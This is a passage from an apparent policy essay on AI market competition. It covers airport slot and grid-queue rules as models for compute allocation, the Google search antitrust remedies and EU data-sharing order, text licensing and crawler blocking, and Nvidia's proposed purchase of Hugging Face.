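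A use requirement can lead companies to waste capacity just to keep it, as has happened at airports. At crowded European airports, an airline keeps its take-off and landing slots for the next season only if it uses at least 80 percent of them, and some airlines have flown nearly empty planes to meet this requirement. In the winter of 2006 to 2007, British Mediterranean Airways flew an empty Airbus between London Heathrow and Cardiff six days a week to keep a slot it had used for flights to Uzbekistan. The EU suspended the rule in March 2020 because of the pandemic, then brought it back in stages. In the winter of 2021 to 2022, Lufthansa said it would have to operate 18,000 unnecessary flights to protect its slots. The European Commission disputed this, saying that airlines could claim exemptions. Lufthansa also had an interest in weaker rules, so its number may be too high.

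The slot rules also reserve half of any returned slots for new entrants. This has had little effect at the most crowded airports, where airlines rarely give up a good slot. British Airways and its sister airlines still hold about half of Heathrow's slots.

An AI company could defeat a use requirement much more cheaply than an airline can. According to Epoch AI, a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, so its owner could keep every chip busy with pointless work for about 2.4 percent of the construction cost each year. A regulator would struggle to show that the work was pointless, since developers run thousands of experiments that produce nothing useful. The requirement would waste electricity and free up very little capacity.

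The rules for connecting to electricity grids are a better model. Developers used to join the connection queue early and cheaply, often with several speculative projects at once, which delayed serious projects. In 2023 American federal regulators told grid operators to study projects in groups, give priority to those that were ready, and charge larger deposits and withdrawal penalties. Great Britain's grid operator went further in 2025 and began to reorder its queue according to whether projects had land and planning progress and fitted the national energy plan. The review cut a queue of more than 700 gigawatts by over half.

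Ohio has tried a similar approach with data centres. Since July 2025, new data centres above 25 megawatts that connect to AEP Ohio, a large utility, have had to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Requests for connections then fell from more than 30 gigawatts to 13, so many of the earlier requests were evidently not firm plans. Some requests for memory are probably not firm either, and SK hynix's deposits serve the same purpose as Ohio's rule.

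A rule that requires long payment commitments favours wealthy companies. Google can promise 12 years of payments more easily than a cooperative can, and a ministry may be unable to commit beyond its next budget. Ohio avoids most of this harm by exempting smaller sites, and a machine the size of the Alps supercomputer would fall well below the threshold. Grid operators elsewhere could judge readiness by land, permits and signed equipment contracts, and ask public bodies for lower deposits. They already have authority over the connection queue, so this remedy needs the least new law.

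The gas settlements are a better guide than the slot rules for chips inside a cloud company's data centres. A competition authority that proved foreclosure could order the company to offer a fixed share of its new capacity to smaller developers at its usual prices. Without such proof, a government could still negotiate for the company to set aside a few percent of the compute for public use in exchange for tax relief, public land or a fast grid connection. On a one-gigawatt site, 2 percent would be 20 megawatts, probably more than Alps draws. The share should consist of new chips and be renewed whenever the company replaces its equipment, so that the public isn't left with outdated machines.

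Public buyers can also order early, as the incumbents do, and pool their orders. SK hynix leaves nearly half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity outside long-term agreements. Several countries could also place a joint five-year order with a server manufacturer that has its own memory contracts. They would then face the same risk as the companies, that the technology becomes outdated before the contract ends.

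### If spending on AI collapses

A fall in AI investment would ease the shortage and might also put data centres up for sale. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that unless regulators act first, the dominant companies could then absorb their rivals, as happened with American railroads. After the panic of 1893 pushed many railroads into bankruptcy, bankers such as J. P. Morgan reorganised them into larger systems. By 1906, seven groups controlled about two thirds of the country's track.

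The present ownership of compute makes a similar outcome likely. The five largest owners have other profitable businesses, although Alphabet and Meta are now spending more cash than they bring in. In a crisis, the most likely sellers are smaller cloud firms and developers that borrowed to build, and the five would be the buyers with the most money. Alcoa made the better offer for the Hurricane Creek alumina plant, but the American government owned it and could turn Alcoa down. The government has no such control over private data centres, whose lenders would want the highest bid.

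The telecoms crash of 2001 had a better result for public buyers. Carriers had laid far more optical fibre than they could use, and American universities leased some of it cheaply to build National LambdaRail, a national research network that ran until 2014. Google also bought spare fibre. Fibre laid in 1999 still worked well ten years later, whereas a chip from a failed data centre might be worth little after three or four.

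The buildings, cooling and above all the power connections would keep their value for longer. Servers make up about 60 percent of the lifetime cost of a large AI data centre, so a public buyer that took over an empty building would save part of the remaining 40 percent and, perhaps more importantly, years of waiting for a power connection. But even a government that was given a data centre could be unable to afford to run it. At Epoch AI's rate, operating 10 megawatts costs about $9 million a year, more than the yearly cash budget of the Swiss AI Initiative.

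Merger law gives public bidders a little help. In the United States, a company that wants to buy a failing competitor can argue that the purchase does not harm competition because the competitor would disappear anyway. The argument fails if another buyer has made a reasonable offer that would harm competition less. A public body with money already approved could therefore block a sale to an incumbent by making a reasonable offer, even a lower one. The offer would have to be ready before the crash, but legislatures rarely approve money for assets that are not yet for sale.

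## The Google search case: default placements and search data

A public provider with enough chips would still have to reach users, whose phones and browsers come with another company's service set as the default. In 2021 Google paid $26.3 billion to have its search engine installed as the default, and in 2022 it paid Apple alone about $20 billion. In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that these contracts had unlawfully protected Google's monopoly in search. His remedy limits how Google may place Gemini, its AI assistant, and requires Google to share some search data with competitors.

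### How an exclusive contract can shut out a rival that buyers prefer

Economists of the Chicago school argued that an incumbent could not profitably pay buyers to refuse a better rival. Suppose a monopoly earns the incumbent 6 per buyer and costs each buyer 8. The buyer loses more than the incumbent gains because the high price also prevents some purchases that would have benefited both. A lone buyer would want at least 8 to give up the chance of a cheaper supplier, and the incumbent would offer at most 6. On this view, buyers who sign exclusive contracts must be getting something useful in return, such as better service.

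Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley pointed out in *Naked Exclusion* (1991) that an entrant often needs a minimum number of customers to cover its costs. Suppose there are three buyers and the entrant needs two of them. The incumbent can pay two buyers 8 each to buy only from it, which costs 16, and then charge all three the monopoly price, which earns 18. Together the buyers lose 24 and get back only 16, and the third buyer gets nothing.

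Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston, who corrected and extended this analysis in 2000, showed that an incumbent can do even better by dividing the buyers, for example by approaching them one at a time. If the first buyer refuses, the incumbent can still profitably sign the other two for 16. Refusing would therefore not protect the first buyer from the monopoly price, so that buyer will sign for almost nothing. The second buyer will too, because the incumbent would pay the third buyer 8 if the second refused.

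| Situation | Contracts needed | Cost of contracts | Monopoly profit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer | 1 | 8 | 6 | Rival enters |
| Three buyers, rival needs one | 3 | 24 | 18 | Rival enters |
| Three buyers, rival needs two | 2 | 16 | 18 | Rival stays out |
| The same, approached one at a time | 2 | Almost 0 | 18 | Rival stays out |
| The same three buyers in a purchasing cooperative | 1 | 24 | 18 | Rival enters |

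A cooperative purchasing for all three buyers would demand 24, more than the incumbent could pay. Buyers who only talk to each other have less protection. Landeo and Spier's *Naked Exclusion* (2009) found in a lab experiment that letting buyers communicate made exclusive contracts less effective when the seller had to make everyone the same offer. When the seller could offer buyers different terms, exclusion became more common even though they could communicate.

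Exclusion still works only under particular conditions. In a later reply also called *Naked Exclusion*, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) agreed that it is normally unprofitable. *Can Naked Exclusion Be Procompetitive* (Gratz and Reisinger, 2011) describes a case in which the buyers are competing firms and exclusive contracts lower consumer prices. A court therefore has to examine what a contract did in its own market.

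### What Google bought with its payments

Google's contracts were with browser developers such as Apple and Mozilla, with Android phone makers and with wireless carriers. Mehta found that the contracts covered roughly half of all searches in the United States. Google handled about 90 percent of American searches and about 95 percent of those on phones.

Search engines need scale partly because they learn from what people type and click. Google received about nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined. A new search engine without a default placement gets few queries, so it improves slowly and gives phone makers little reason to choose it. Neeva, a subscription search engine co-founded by a former head of Google's advertising business, closed its consumer service in 2023. Its founders said persuading people to switch was harder than building the product.

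Google's case differs from the three-buyer example because Apple and Samsung signed the contracts, but weak competition harmed the people who searched and the companies that advertised. MediaPost's *DOJ Fights Google's 'Premature' Request To Stay Antitrust Order* quotes Mehta's finding that Google charged "supracompetitive prices" for its text advertisements. Google had to compensate only the firms that controlled the placement, not the users and advertisers. A cooperative of phone users could have refused such an offer, but Apple had little reason to.

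Google argues that it won the placements by being better. It told the appeals court, "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). Mehta called Google the best search engine in the industry, and Apple's head of services, Eddy Cue, testified that no price Microsoft could offer would have persuaded Apple to use Bing instead. Vaheesan, a strong critic of Google, accepts in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (2026) that the company first won the market with a superior product.

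Quality does not fully explain why people use Google, though. Google estimated that it would lose 60 to 80 percent of its searches on iPhones and iPads if Apple changed the default. It also found in a 2020 test that making its results considerably worse would not reduce its revenue. Both results suggest that many people use whichever search engine is the default.

The best outside evidence supports both sides. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with American desktop users. Making Google users choose a search engine raised Bing's share by only about one percentage point. But a third of those paid to use Bing for two weeks preferred to keep it, and many people whose default the researchers had changed to Bing never changed it back. This suggests that a trial period would help an unfamiliar public assistant more than a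 menu of choices would.

The test from DuPont's case, whether a step would be profitable if it had no effect on rivals, is of limited use here. Nobody would pay for a default placement that no rival could take, so every bid for one fails the test, including a newcomer's. Google's contract terms are better evidence because they went further than winning a placement. Google licensed its app store to phone makers together with its search app, and some of its revenue-sharing deals barred partners from carrying rival search engines at all.

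### The remedy, and why it covers Gemini

Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, show users a choice screen or stop paying for defaults altogether, according to the opinion the US District Court for the District of Columbia issued with the judgment. He thought ending the payments would harm the companies that received them, in some cases severely. Mozilla, which is owned by a nonprofit, gets most of its income from Google, so a ban meant to help small rivals might have destroyed one of the few independent browsers.

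The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) restricts Google's contracts. Google may not require phone makers to install Search, Chrome or Gemini as a condition of licensing its app store, or pay anyone to leave out a rival's search engine, browser or AI assistant. Deals that pay for placement must end within a year. Apple and other browser developers must be free to promote competitors, and according to Mondaq, a partner can choose a different default for each device and each place where users can search.

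Mehta included Gemini in the remedy even though he had not found that Google held a monopoly in AI assistants. People increasingly ask assistants the questions they used to type into a search engine, and he didn't want Google to repeat the method it had used in search. This was unusual, since courts generally act on exclusion only after it has happened. The remedy came early enough to matter, because Google had started paying Samsung to install Gemini on Samsung phones only in January 2025. At the remedy hearings, an executive of the AI search company Perplexity testified that Google's contract had prevented Motorola from making Perplexity the default assistant on its phones.

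Google must also supply data at marginal cost to what the judgment calls qualified competitors. They will get a list of the addresses in Google's web index, with each page's spam score and the dates Google first saw and last visited it, but not the pages themselves. They will also get the records behind two of Google's ranking systems: Glue, which records what people searched for and how they responded to the results, and RankEmbed, which uses search logs to match queries with pages. Google does not have to share its advertising data, algorithms or trained models.

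Qualified competitors can also buy Google's search results for five years and show them to their own users. In the first year they can use the results for at most 40 percent of their American queries, and the limit then falls so that they have to build their own search engines.

### Appeals and delays

Both sides have appealed. Google wants the whole verdict reversed. The enforcers want the appeals court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states argue that without a ban, Google would remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). In October 2026 the Justice Department and Google jointly asked the court to hear arguments as soon as 9 December (Law360's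 *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

The contract rules have applied since 3 February 2026. Google did not ask the judge to suspend them during the appeal, but it did ask him to suspend the requirement to share data and search results. In May he declined because sharing was still months away and nobody could yet point to concrete harm (MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026)), but Google can ask again.

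The enforcers decide which competitors qualify and how to protect users' privacy, and a five-person technical committee must advise them on both. The court appointed three members in January, but they could not start work until 30 March, after negotiations over their terms had finished. In May, the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) projected that competitors would receive data in late autumn 2026 or early winter 2027 "at the earliest". In August, the parties were still discussing who would cover the committee's staff against legal claims (US Department of Justice, 2026). In October, Google complained that the enforcers' proposals went beyond the judge's order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

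Some of this delay was to be expected, and Mehta allowed a year for setting up the committee. But the judgment expires in February 2032 whether or not the committee starts on time, so Google benefits from each month spent settling disputes. Search is also changing quickly, and data that competitors receive in 2027 may reach them after AI assistants have already reshaped the market.

The two sides also disagreed about whether Google's outside lawyers could see applicants' plans to compete. According to Courthouse News, the Justice Department warned that this access could drive applicants away. A court has good reason to let a defendant check who will receive its data, but an entrant that has to describe its plans to the incumbent's lawyers before it can start takes a risk that ordinary entrants do not.

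### The European order

The European Commission reached a similar result without having to prove a monopoly in court. In July 2026 it used the Digital Markets Act, which imposes duties on the largest online platforms, to make Google share anonymised search data. Rival search engines and chatbots that search the web can apply for the data (Southern, 2026, *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*). The Commission also ordered Google to open 11 Android features to competitors, according to The News International's *Google ordered to open search data to AI rivals under EU rules* (2026).

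| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Search engines, sellers of search advertising and general AI assistants | Search engines and chatbots that search the web |
| Data | Index list; click records at least twice | Daily search records |
| Price | Marginal cost | Based on cost |
| Duration | Until February 2032 | Five years |
| Expected start | Late 2026 or early 2027 at the earliest | January 2027 |
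| Main checks | Security and privacy audits, a plan to compete, national security | External audits |

*Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google wanted privacy filters that would have removed more than 90 percent of the distinct queries. Rare queries are the data a small search engine most lacks, but they also identify people most easily. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches with numbers in place of users' names, and within days reporters traced one user to her home in Georgia. Privacy is therefore a serious objection to sharing. An independent party should set the filters, because Google gains when they remove too much.

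At the end of September, Google asked an EU court to suspend the order (The News International, 2026, *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals*). If the court leaves the order in place, companies that license the data will have to pass external audits. DuckDuckGo, a small search engine, objects that nobody outside Google will check the cost and filtering figures Google reports (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*). Since the price depends on Google's costs, those figures will partly determine what competitors pay.

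### Could a public or cooperative provider qualify?

The American judgment's definition of a qualified competitor covers any provider or potential entrant in search, search advertising or general AI assistants in the United States. The competitor doesn't have to be a company or seek a profit, so a university consortium or a cooperative that ran an assistant for American users could apply. At a hearing in October 2025, the Justice Department urged the judge not to place too many limits on who could qualify, while Google (2025) argued for a narrower definition.

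A public or cooperative provider would have to show a plan to invest in search or compete with search engines, pass regular security audits, pose no risk to national security and renew its approval every year. A provider that relies on a legislature to vote its funding each year may struggle to show such a plan. The national security condition would probably exclude a Chinese state-backed model. A Swiss one would be more likely to pass, but the American government would decide.

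Other terms conflict with the way public providers work. A competitor may not share or sell the data without permission, and may use it only to serve people through a search engine, search advertising or an AI assistant. The Apertus team publishes its training data, which it couldn't do with Google's. OpenWebSearch.eu, a publicly funded European project, faces a similar problem because it is building a web index for others to use. The judgment doesn't settle whether a provider could train a model on the data and then let anyone download it.

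The rule that Google has to answer only queries from human users may be a bigger obstacle for chatbots than the 40 percent limit on its search results. The rule excludes "synthetic" queries, a term the judgment doesn't define. An assistant typically turns one question into several searches in its own words. If the licence terms count those searches as synthetic, the offer will be of little use to an assistant.

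The click records would be more useful. According to the court, Google trained RankEmbed on about a hundredth of the data it used for earlier ranking models and got better results, so even a modest organisation could learn something valuable from them. *Designing the Technical Committee* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) considers what would make the data useful to a competitor, including its price, freshness and level of detail. The records would help an assistant find current pages but would do little for mathematics and coding, where Apertus lags furthest behind.

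The organisation that runs an assistant is a better candidate than the one that trains the model. Proton, whose assistant Lumo offers Apertus and can search the web, might qualify in the EU, and its users would benefit whichever model they chose. Ecosia is probably the closest to a cooperative applicant. It is a Berlin search engine that spends its profits on planting trees, and its owners cannot sell it for private gain. It is already building a European search index with the French search engine Qwant. Sharma (2026) argues in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* that the American remedies could succeed even if Google keeps its lead, and organisations like these would be a fair test of that claim.

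### Who gets the assistant's place on the phone

Google pays Apple for default placement in search, but Apple pays Google for the model behind its assistant. In January 2026 the two companies announced a multi-year agreement under which Gemini would underpin Apple's own models and a new version of Siri. Apple reportedly pays Google about $1 billion a year for this, whereas Google pays Apple roughly twenty times as much for search. The amounts differ because a default search engine earns advertising money from each extra query, while an assistant mostly costs money. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. If assistants start to earn money as search engines do, their owners will have the same reason to bid for default placement.

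Apple said it chose Gemini because it was the most capable foundation for its models, which sounds like an ordinary purchasing decision. The one-year limit in the American judgment covers agreements to place Google's own AI products, so it probably does not apply to a Google model running inside Apple's products. A supplier can therefore reach a billion phones without any placement that users or regulators can see. The enforcers have at least begun checking contracts. By May they had obtained a copy of one recent Google agreement, with a partner they did not name.

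ChatGPT is the best evidence that a product can attract users without default placement. OpenAI had no phone, browser or operating system in 2022, but people sought out ChatGPT. This is only limited reassurance for a public provider, because ChatGPT was far ahead of anything else when it launched. A model two years behind the best needs prominent placement more than a leading model does.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has proposed letting qualifying AI assistants appear on the screens where Android and Chrome users choose a search engine. Google opposes the plan, while OpenAI wants broader eligibility rules, according to EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (2026). DuckDuckGo says the proposed method of allocating places could favour large AI apps. If places go to the most popular apps, a public assistant will be left out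 because few people know it. A regulator could reserve one place for a small or nonprofit service, though the experiment with Bing suggests that few users would pick it without having tried it.

A messaging app's owner can exclude rival assistants more directly. In October 2025 Meta announced that from January 2026 it would bar general-purpose chatbots from the WhatsApp service that businesses use to message customers, while its own assistant stayed in the app. Meta said the service was meant for customer support and that chatbots strained its systems. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta in December to suspend the rule, and the European Commission opened its own investigation. Meta later offered to admit rivals in Europe for a fee. WhatsApp had already been carrying the rivals' messages, so cutting them off is more like Otter Tail's refusal to carry power for the towns than like Google's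 payments. For a public service that wants to reach people without building its own app, a fee on each message could be as discouraging as a ban.

### Licences for text

AI companies have also begun paying for text they used to collect for free. Google reportedly pays Reddit about $60 million a year, and Reddit told investors in 2024 that its data licences were worth $203 million in total over two to three years. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI is reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years.

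Few of the announced deals seem to be exclusive. Reddit and the programmers' site Stack Overflow each license content to both Google and OpenAI, and the Associated Press signed with OpenAI in 2023 and with Google in 2025. The contracts are confidential, so some could contain exclusive terms for a particular use. But the theory of exclusive contracts doesn't fit the public evidence about this market.

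Price is a more likely barrier. The fee Google reportedly pays Reddit is about ten times the yearly cash budget of the Swiss AI Initiative. A small provider needs the same text as a large one to train a model, but it has far fewer users to spread the cost over. A seller that negotiates each deal separately also has little reason to deal with a customer who can pay only $100,000.

Reddit's deal with Google shows how a non-exclusive licence can still leave one buyer almost alone. In the summer of 2024 Reddit began blocking crawlers whose owners had no agreement with it, and Bing and DuckDuckGo stopped showing recent posts. For a time Google was the only major search engine that showed them. Reddit said the change had nothing to do with the Google deal and that it would talk to anyone who made enforceable promises about how they used the posts. It had a reasonable motive, since companies were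 copying its users' writing for commercial products without payment, but small search engines without an agreement still lost access to new posts.

### What smaller crawlers can still collect

Other sites have closed in the same way. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) examined the published crawler rules of about 14,000 web domains used in AI training sets. Within a year, more than a quarter of the most important, actively maintained sources in one widely used collection had become fully off limits. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

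These blocks affect developers unequally. OpenAI, Google and others collected much of the web before the blocks appeared. A site can refuse the crawler that feeds Gemini's training, but if it refuses Google's search crawler, it disappears from Google's results. At the remedy hearings, a Google DeepMind executive confirmed that Google's search division could train its AI on pages whose owners had opted out of training for Gemini. Newcomers don't have a service that publishers are as afraid to leave. The blocks also affect Common Crawl, the nonprofit web archive that many university projects rely on.

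Incumbents did not design this advantage, and some of the publishers that block crawlers are suing them. The conflict between the two groups harms public providers. Regulators could reduce this harm by requiring Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI, so that a site could block one and allow the other.

EU copyright law lets research organisations copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access, even when the owner objects, while commercial developers must respect an opt-out. In 2024 a Hamburg court applied the German version of this rule to LAION, a nonprofit that had assembled a large collection of images. It is less clear how far the rule would protect a university that released a model for commercial use.

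Open collections avoid the problem of permission, so the owner of a model trained on them need not fear a lawsuit over its training data. The Common Pile, which an international group of researchers released in 2025, contains eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. The group used it to train 7-billion-parameter models that performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and 2 models of the same size. Common Corpus, another collection, has about 2 trillion tokens, roughly an eighth of what the first Apertus model was trained on. Such collections contain many old books, official documents and computer code but little recent journalism or everyday conversation. They are enough to train a competent model a few years behind the frontier.

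In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The judge in that case had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use. If other courts agree, a licence will mostly provide access and convenience, and a provider that can buy or borrow the text will not need one.

The strongest argument for licences is that they pay writers. If public models could use everything for free, news organisations would lose income from the public sector as well as from search traffic, and there would be less new text to train on. But creators can be paid without setting prices that only a few companies can afford. The Really Simple Licensing standard, which Reddit, Yahoo and other publishers backed in September 2025, lets a site state its terms in a form that crawlers can read. A site can charge each time a crawler visits or each time a model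 uses its text in an answer. With a fee per answer, a small provider would pay little at first and more as its use grew.

A government can also buy a licence on behalf of everyone who builds models in its language. In 2024, Norwegian researchers working with the country's National Library trained models with and without copyrighted material. Newspapers and nonfiction books improved results on Norwegian tasks, while fiction did not help and may have made them worse. A small country could use findings like these to choose which text to pay for. Its publishers would have a customer besides the large AI companies, and its universities would not have to negotiate with each newspaper.

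## Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face: control of where open models are shared

A developer that gives its model away still has to put it where people will find it, which usually means Hugging Face, a website where developers share models for anyone to download. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Nvidia sells chips to most AI developers, including public ones. It also releases its own open models and has invested in companies that sell closed ones.

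### Why open models depend on one website

Hugging Face stores model files and gives each model a page with documentation, discussion and a download count. Developers can share public models there for free. The company earns about $150 million a year, mostly from paid services such as private storage or computers to run models on. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), says the site has more than 18 million users and more than 3 million models.

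Hugging Face also writes Transformers, a free software library that many programmers use to load models. A programmer types a model's name, and the library fetches the files from Hugging Face by default. noze's *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face* points out that this default address is written into the library. Anyone can change it with one setting, but most people have no reason to. The effect resembles that of Google's default placements on phones, though Hugging Face didn't have to pay for it.

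The Apertus team publishes its models on Hugging Face. The Public AI Inference Utility, which runs Apertus for the public, is also one of the outside services that users can choose on the site. A university group has no app with millions of users, so it relies on the site more than a company like OpenAI does.

A public provider could leave Hugging Face and still distribute its files. The French company Mistral released its first model in 2023 as a link on a file-sharing network, and Chinese developers, whose users can't normally reach Hugging Face, also publish on Alibaba's site ModelScope. But a provider that left would lose Hugging Face's audience and would have to persuade the makers of other software to fetch its model from a different address.

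### The deal and the authorities that could review it

Nvidia signed the agreement on 2 September and announced it the next day. Its regulatory filing lists about $11.9 billion for Hugging Face's shareholders and up to about $1 billion to retain staff, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026). Huang wrote that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had approached him. Hugging Face already runs its paid hosting services on Nvidia's chips, Fortune (2026) reports.

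Huang promised that the site would stay open to every developer's models, keep supporting other companies' chips and clouds, and never require Nvidia's hardware. He made these promises in a blog post, so outsiders would have trouble enforcing them. Nvidia could also keep them and still make the site work much better with its own chips than with rivals' chips.

In late October, Reuters reported that the US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use the site to hurt rivals (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). The questions accompany an investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. The department is also reportedly examining whether Nvidia arranged a $20 billion deal with the chip start-up Groq to avoid a merger review. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and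 hired its top executives instead of buying the company.

A review is less certain in the EU. American companies must report mergers above a certain price, but the EU's thresholds are based on revenue. At least two of the companies must normally each earn more than €250 million a year within the EU (Bologa, 2026, *AI Antitrust*), and Hugging Face earns about €130 million worldwide. A lower threshold of €100 million covers some mergers that affect several countries, but Hugging Face would need to earn more than three quarters of its revenue in the EU to reach it. The rule therefore misses Hugging Face, which matters because so many people use its free service.

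A national authority can still ask the European Commission to review a merger that falls below the thresholds. Italy did this in 2024 when Nvidia bought Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software divides work among AI chips. Nvidia challenged the review, and an EU court is due to rule on 16 December 2026. If Nvidia wins, the Commission may find it harder to review the Hugging Face deal. But Germany and Austria can review some mergers based on the purchase price, if the company being bought does enough business there, and they could refer the case to the Commission.

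Ten civil society organisations have asked European competition authorities to investigate. They warn that Nvidia could steer Europe's open-source developers towards its own products, so that Europe would depend on a foreign chip company instead of foreign model companies. Bologa reports that European regulators are scrutinising Nvidia's promises, but none appeared to have opened a formal merger review by early December. The American inquiry was still open, and Nvidia expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

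### What Nvidia could do to rivals

When a company buys a business that its rivals rely on, competition authorities usually ask whether it could use the business to disadvantage those rivals, whether it would profit from doing so, and whether competition would suffer. To block the merger on these grounds, an authority must find that all three are true. Nvidia's rivals here are other chip makers, other developers of open models and, to some extent, the cloud companies that run models for customers.

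Nvidia could most easily change the ranking. Hugging Face lists popular models on its front page and orders its search results, and Nvidia, which has published more than 500 models there, could move its own up. Google similarly placed its own shopping service above competing ones, and the European Commission fined it €2.4 billion in 2017. Users who already want Apertus would still find it by name. A lower ranking would do more harm to a new public model for a small language, because many of its potential users don't yet know it exists.

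Charging developers for hosting would do more damage, because those who give their models away have no sales to cover the fees. The smaller Apertus model takes up about 16 gigabytes, and a typical cloud price for delivering large volumes of data is 5 cents a gigabyte. At that price, if each of Apertus's six million downloads had been a full copy of the smaller model, delivery would have cost $4.8 million. Many of the counted downloads were probably partial or repeated, but even a tenth of that sum would be a large expense for a programme that planned to spend about CHF 2 million on its projects' staff in 2025.

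Nvidia could also change the software to make its own cloud the first choice for running a model, or tune the Transformers library for its own chips before rival chips. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia executive, argued that a model's weights are only numbers, and that the open programs most people use to run them, such as vLLM, already work on every kind of AI chip (SiliconANGLE). This is a good answer to the worry that models would stop working on other hardware, but it doesn't address slower performance or months of delay. It would be hard to prove that either was deliberate, because Nvidia's engineers know their own chips best.

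Support for other chips matters to public providers because some of them don't use Nvidia's. LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, uses chips from Nvidia's rival AMD, and Finnish researchers trained their Poro language models on it. If the standard software ran badly on AMD chips, groups like theirs would have to hire engineers to fix it or buy from Nvidia next time.

According to Ynetnews' *Nvidia's next AI play*, owning the site would also let Nvidia see more closely which technologies developers are adopting. That could help it respond to a rival chip before the rival had many customers.

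### Whether Nvidia would gain

Hugging Face's revenue gives Nvidia little reason to treat rivals well. Meta's planned purchase of H100s valued the chips at nearly $30,000 each. Even if mistreating rivals cost Hugging Face all of its $150 million in annual revenue, Nvidia could make up the loss by selling 7,500 more chips a year, assuming it makes $20,000 on each. The Alps supercomputer has more chips than that.

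Nvidia is paying about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue, which shows that it expects to earn the money elsewhere. At the same $20,000 a chip, a 10 percent annual return on $12.9 billion would take about 65,000 extra chip sales a year. Nvidia could get those sales by steering developers away from rival chips, or it could get them if open models became more popular, because people usually run open models on Nvidia's chips. The high price is therefore weak evidence that Nvidia plans to exclude anyone.

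Nvidia has a strong reason to want more model developers. OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta are designing their own chips, and thousands of smaller developers would make Nvidia less dependent on these large customers. Every university that trains a model and every ministry that runs one is a possible customer. If Apertus took users from OpenAI, Nvidia would still sell the chips, and Apertus's Swiss developers are less likely than OpenAI to design their own. Nvidia's interest in public providers is therefore close to the opposite of a leading model developer's. It would probably keep hosting their models for free and might give them engineering help.

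Nvidia's investments give it some reason to restrict open models. Fortune (2026) reports that by August it had put nearly $50 billion into laboratories that develop advanced models. Free or cheap open models could lower the value of those stakes and leave the laboratories with less money to spend on chips. But Nvidia owns only part of each laboratory and keeps all the profit on its chips, and it could protect closed models without paying $12.9 billion for an open-model site. Its own models give it little reason to restrict open ones, because it gives them away and makes its money on hardware.

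A public provider has little to fear from the purchase as long as it uses Nvidia's chips. The purchase is more likely to hurt AMD and other chip makers, and a public provider would then pay more for its next machine. If weaker competition made servers 10 percent more expensive, a large AI data centre would cost about 6 percent more over its lifetime, since servers are about 60 percent of the total. Hugging Face probably couldn't weaken chip competition that much, because the largest buyers of rival chips are cloud companies that have their own engineers and don't choose hardware by looking at a model-sharing site.

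The Commission cleared the Run:ai purchase without conditions in December 2024 after finding that customers could use other software. PYMNTS reported in *EU Probes Nvidia Over Alleged Bundling Practices Amid Run:ai Acquisition Scrutiny* that the Commission's questionnaire had asked whether discounts pushed customers into buying Nvidia's software with its chips. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, criticised the clearance in *European Commission will rue decision not to fully investigate NVIDIA's acquisition* for deepening Europe's reliance on one supplier. The Commission's reason for clearing Run:ai would be harder to apply to Hugging Face, because no other site outside China has a comparable collection of models and users.

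### What became of earlier promises

Microsoft's purchase of GitHub, the main site for sharing software code, is the closest precedent. Microsoft promised in 2018 to keep GitHub open to all developers, clouds and programming tools. The European Commission cleared the deal without conditions, reasoning that developers would leave if Microsoft made the site worse. GitHub has stayed open and still works with rival clouds, but its newer coding assistant, Copilot, offered only models from Microsoft's partner OpenAI until late 2024. This suggests that Nvidia would leave Hugging Face's hosting alone but favour itself in new Hugging Face products, which a promise limited to the present service wouldn't cover.

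Binding promises have a mixed record. When the cable company Comcast bought control of the broadcaster NBCUniversal in 2011, American regulators required it to place independent news channels alongside the other news channels in its line-up. Bloomberg complained that June that Comcast had left its channel out of the main group of news channels. Regulators ruled for Bloomberg in 2012 and rejected Comcast's appeal in September 2013, more than two years into the condition's seven-year term. If a new model lost its place in Hugging Face's rankings and a complaint took two years to resolve, the model would be obsolete by the time its developer won.

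Promises also expire. Google bought the flight-search company ITA in 2011 and had to keep licensing ITA's software to travel sites for five years. The obligation ended in 2016, and in 2018 Google closed the version it offered to small developers.
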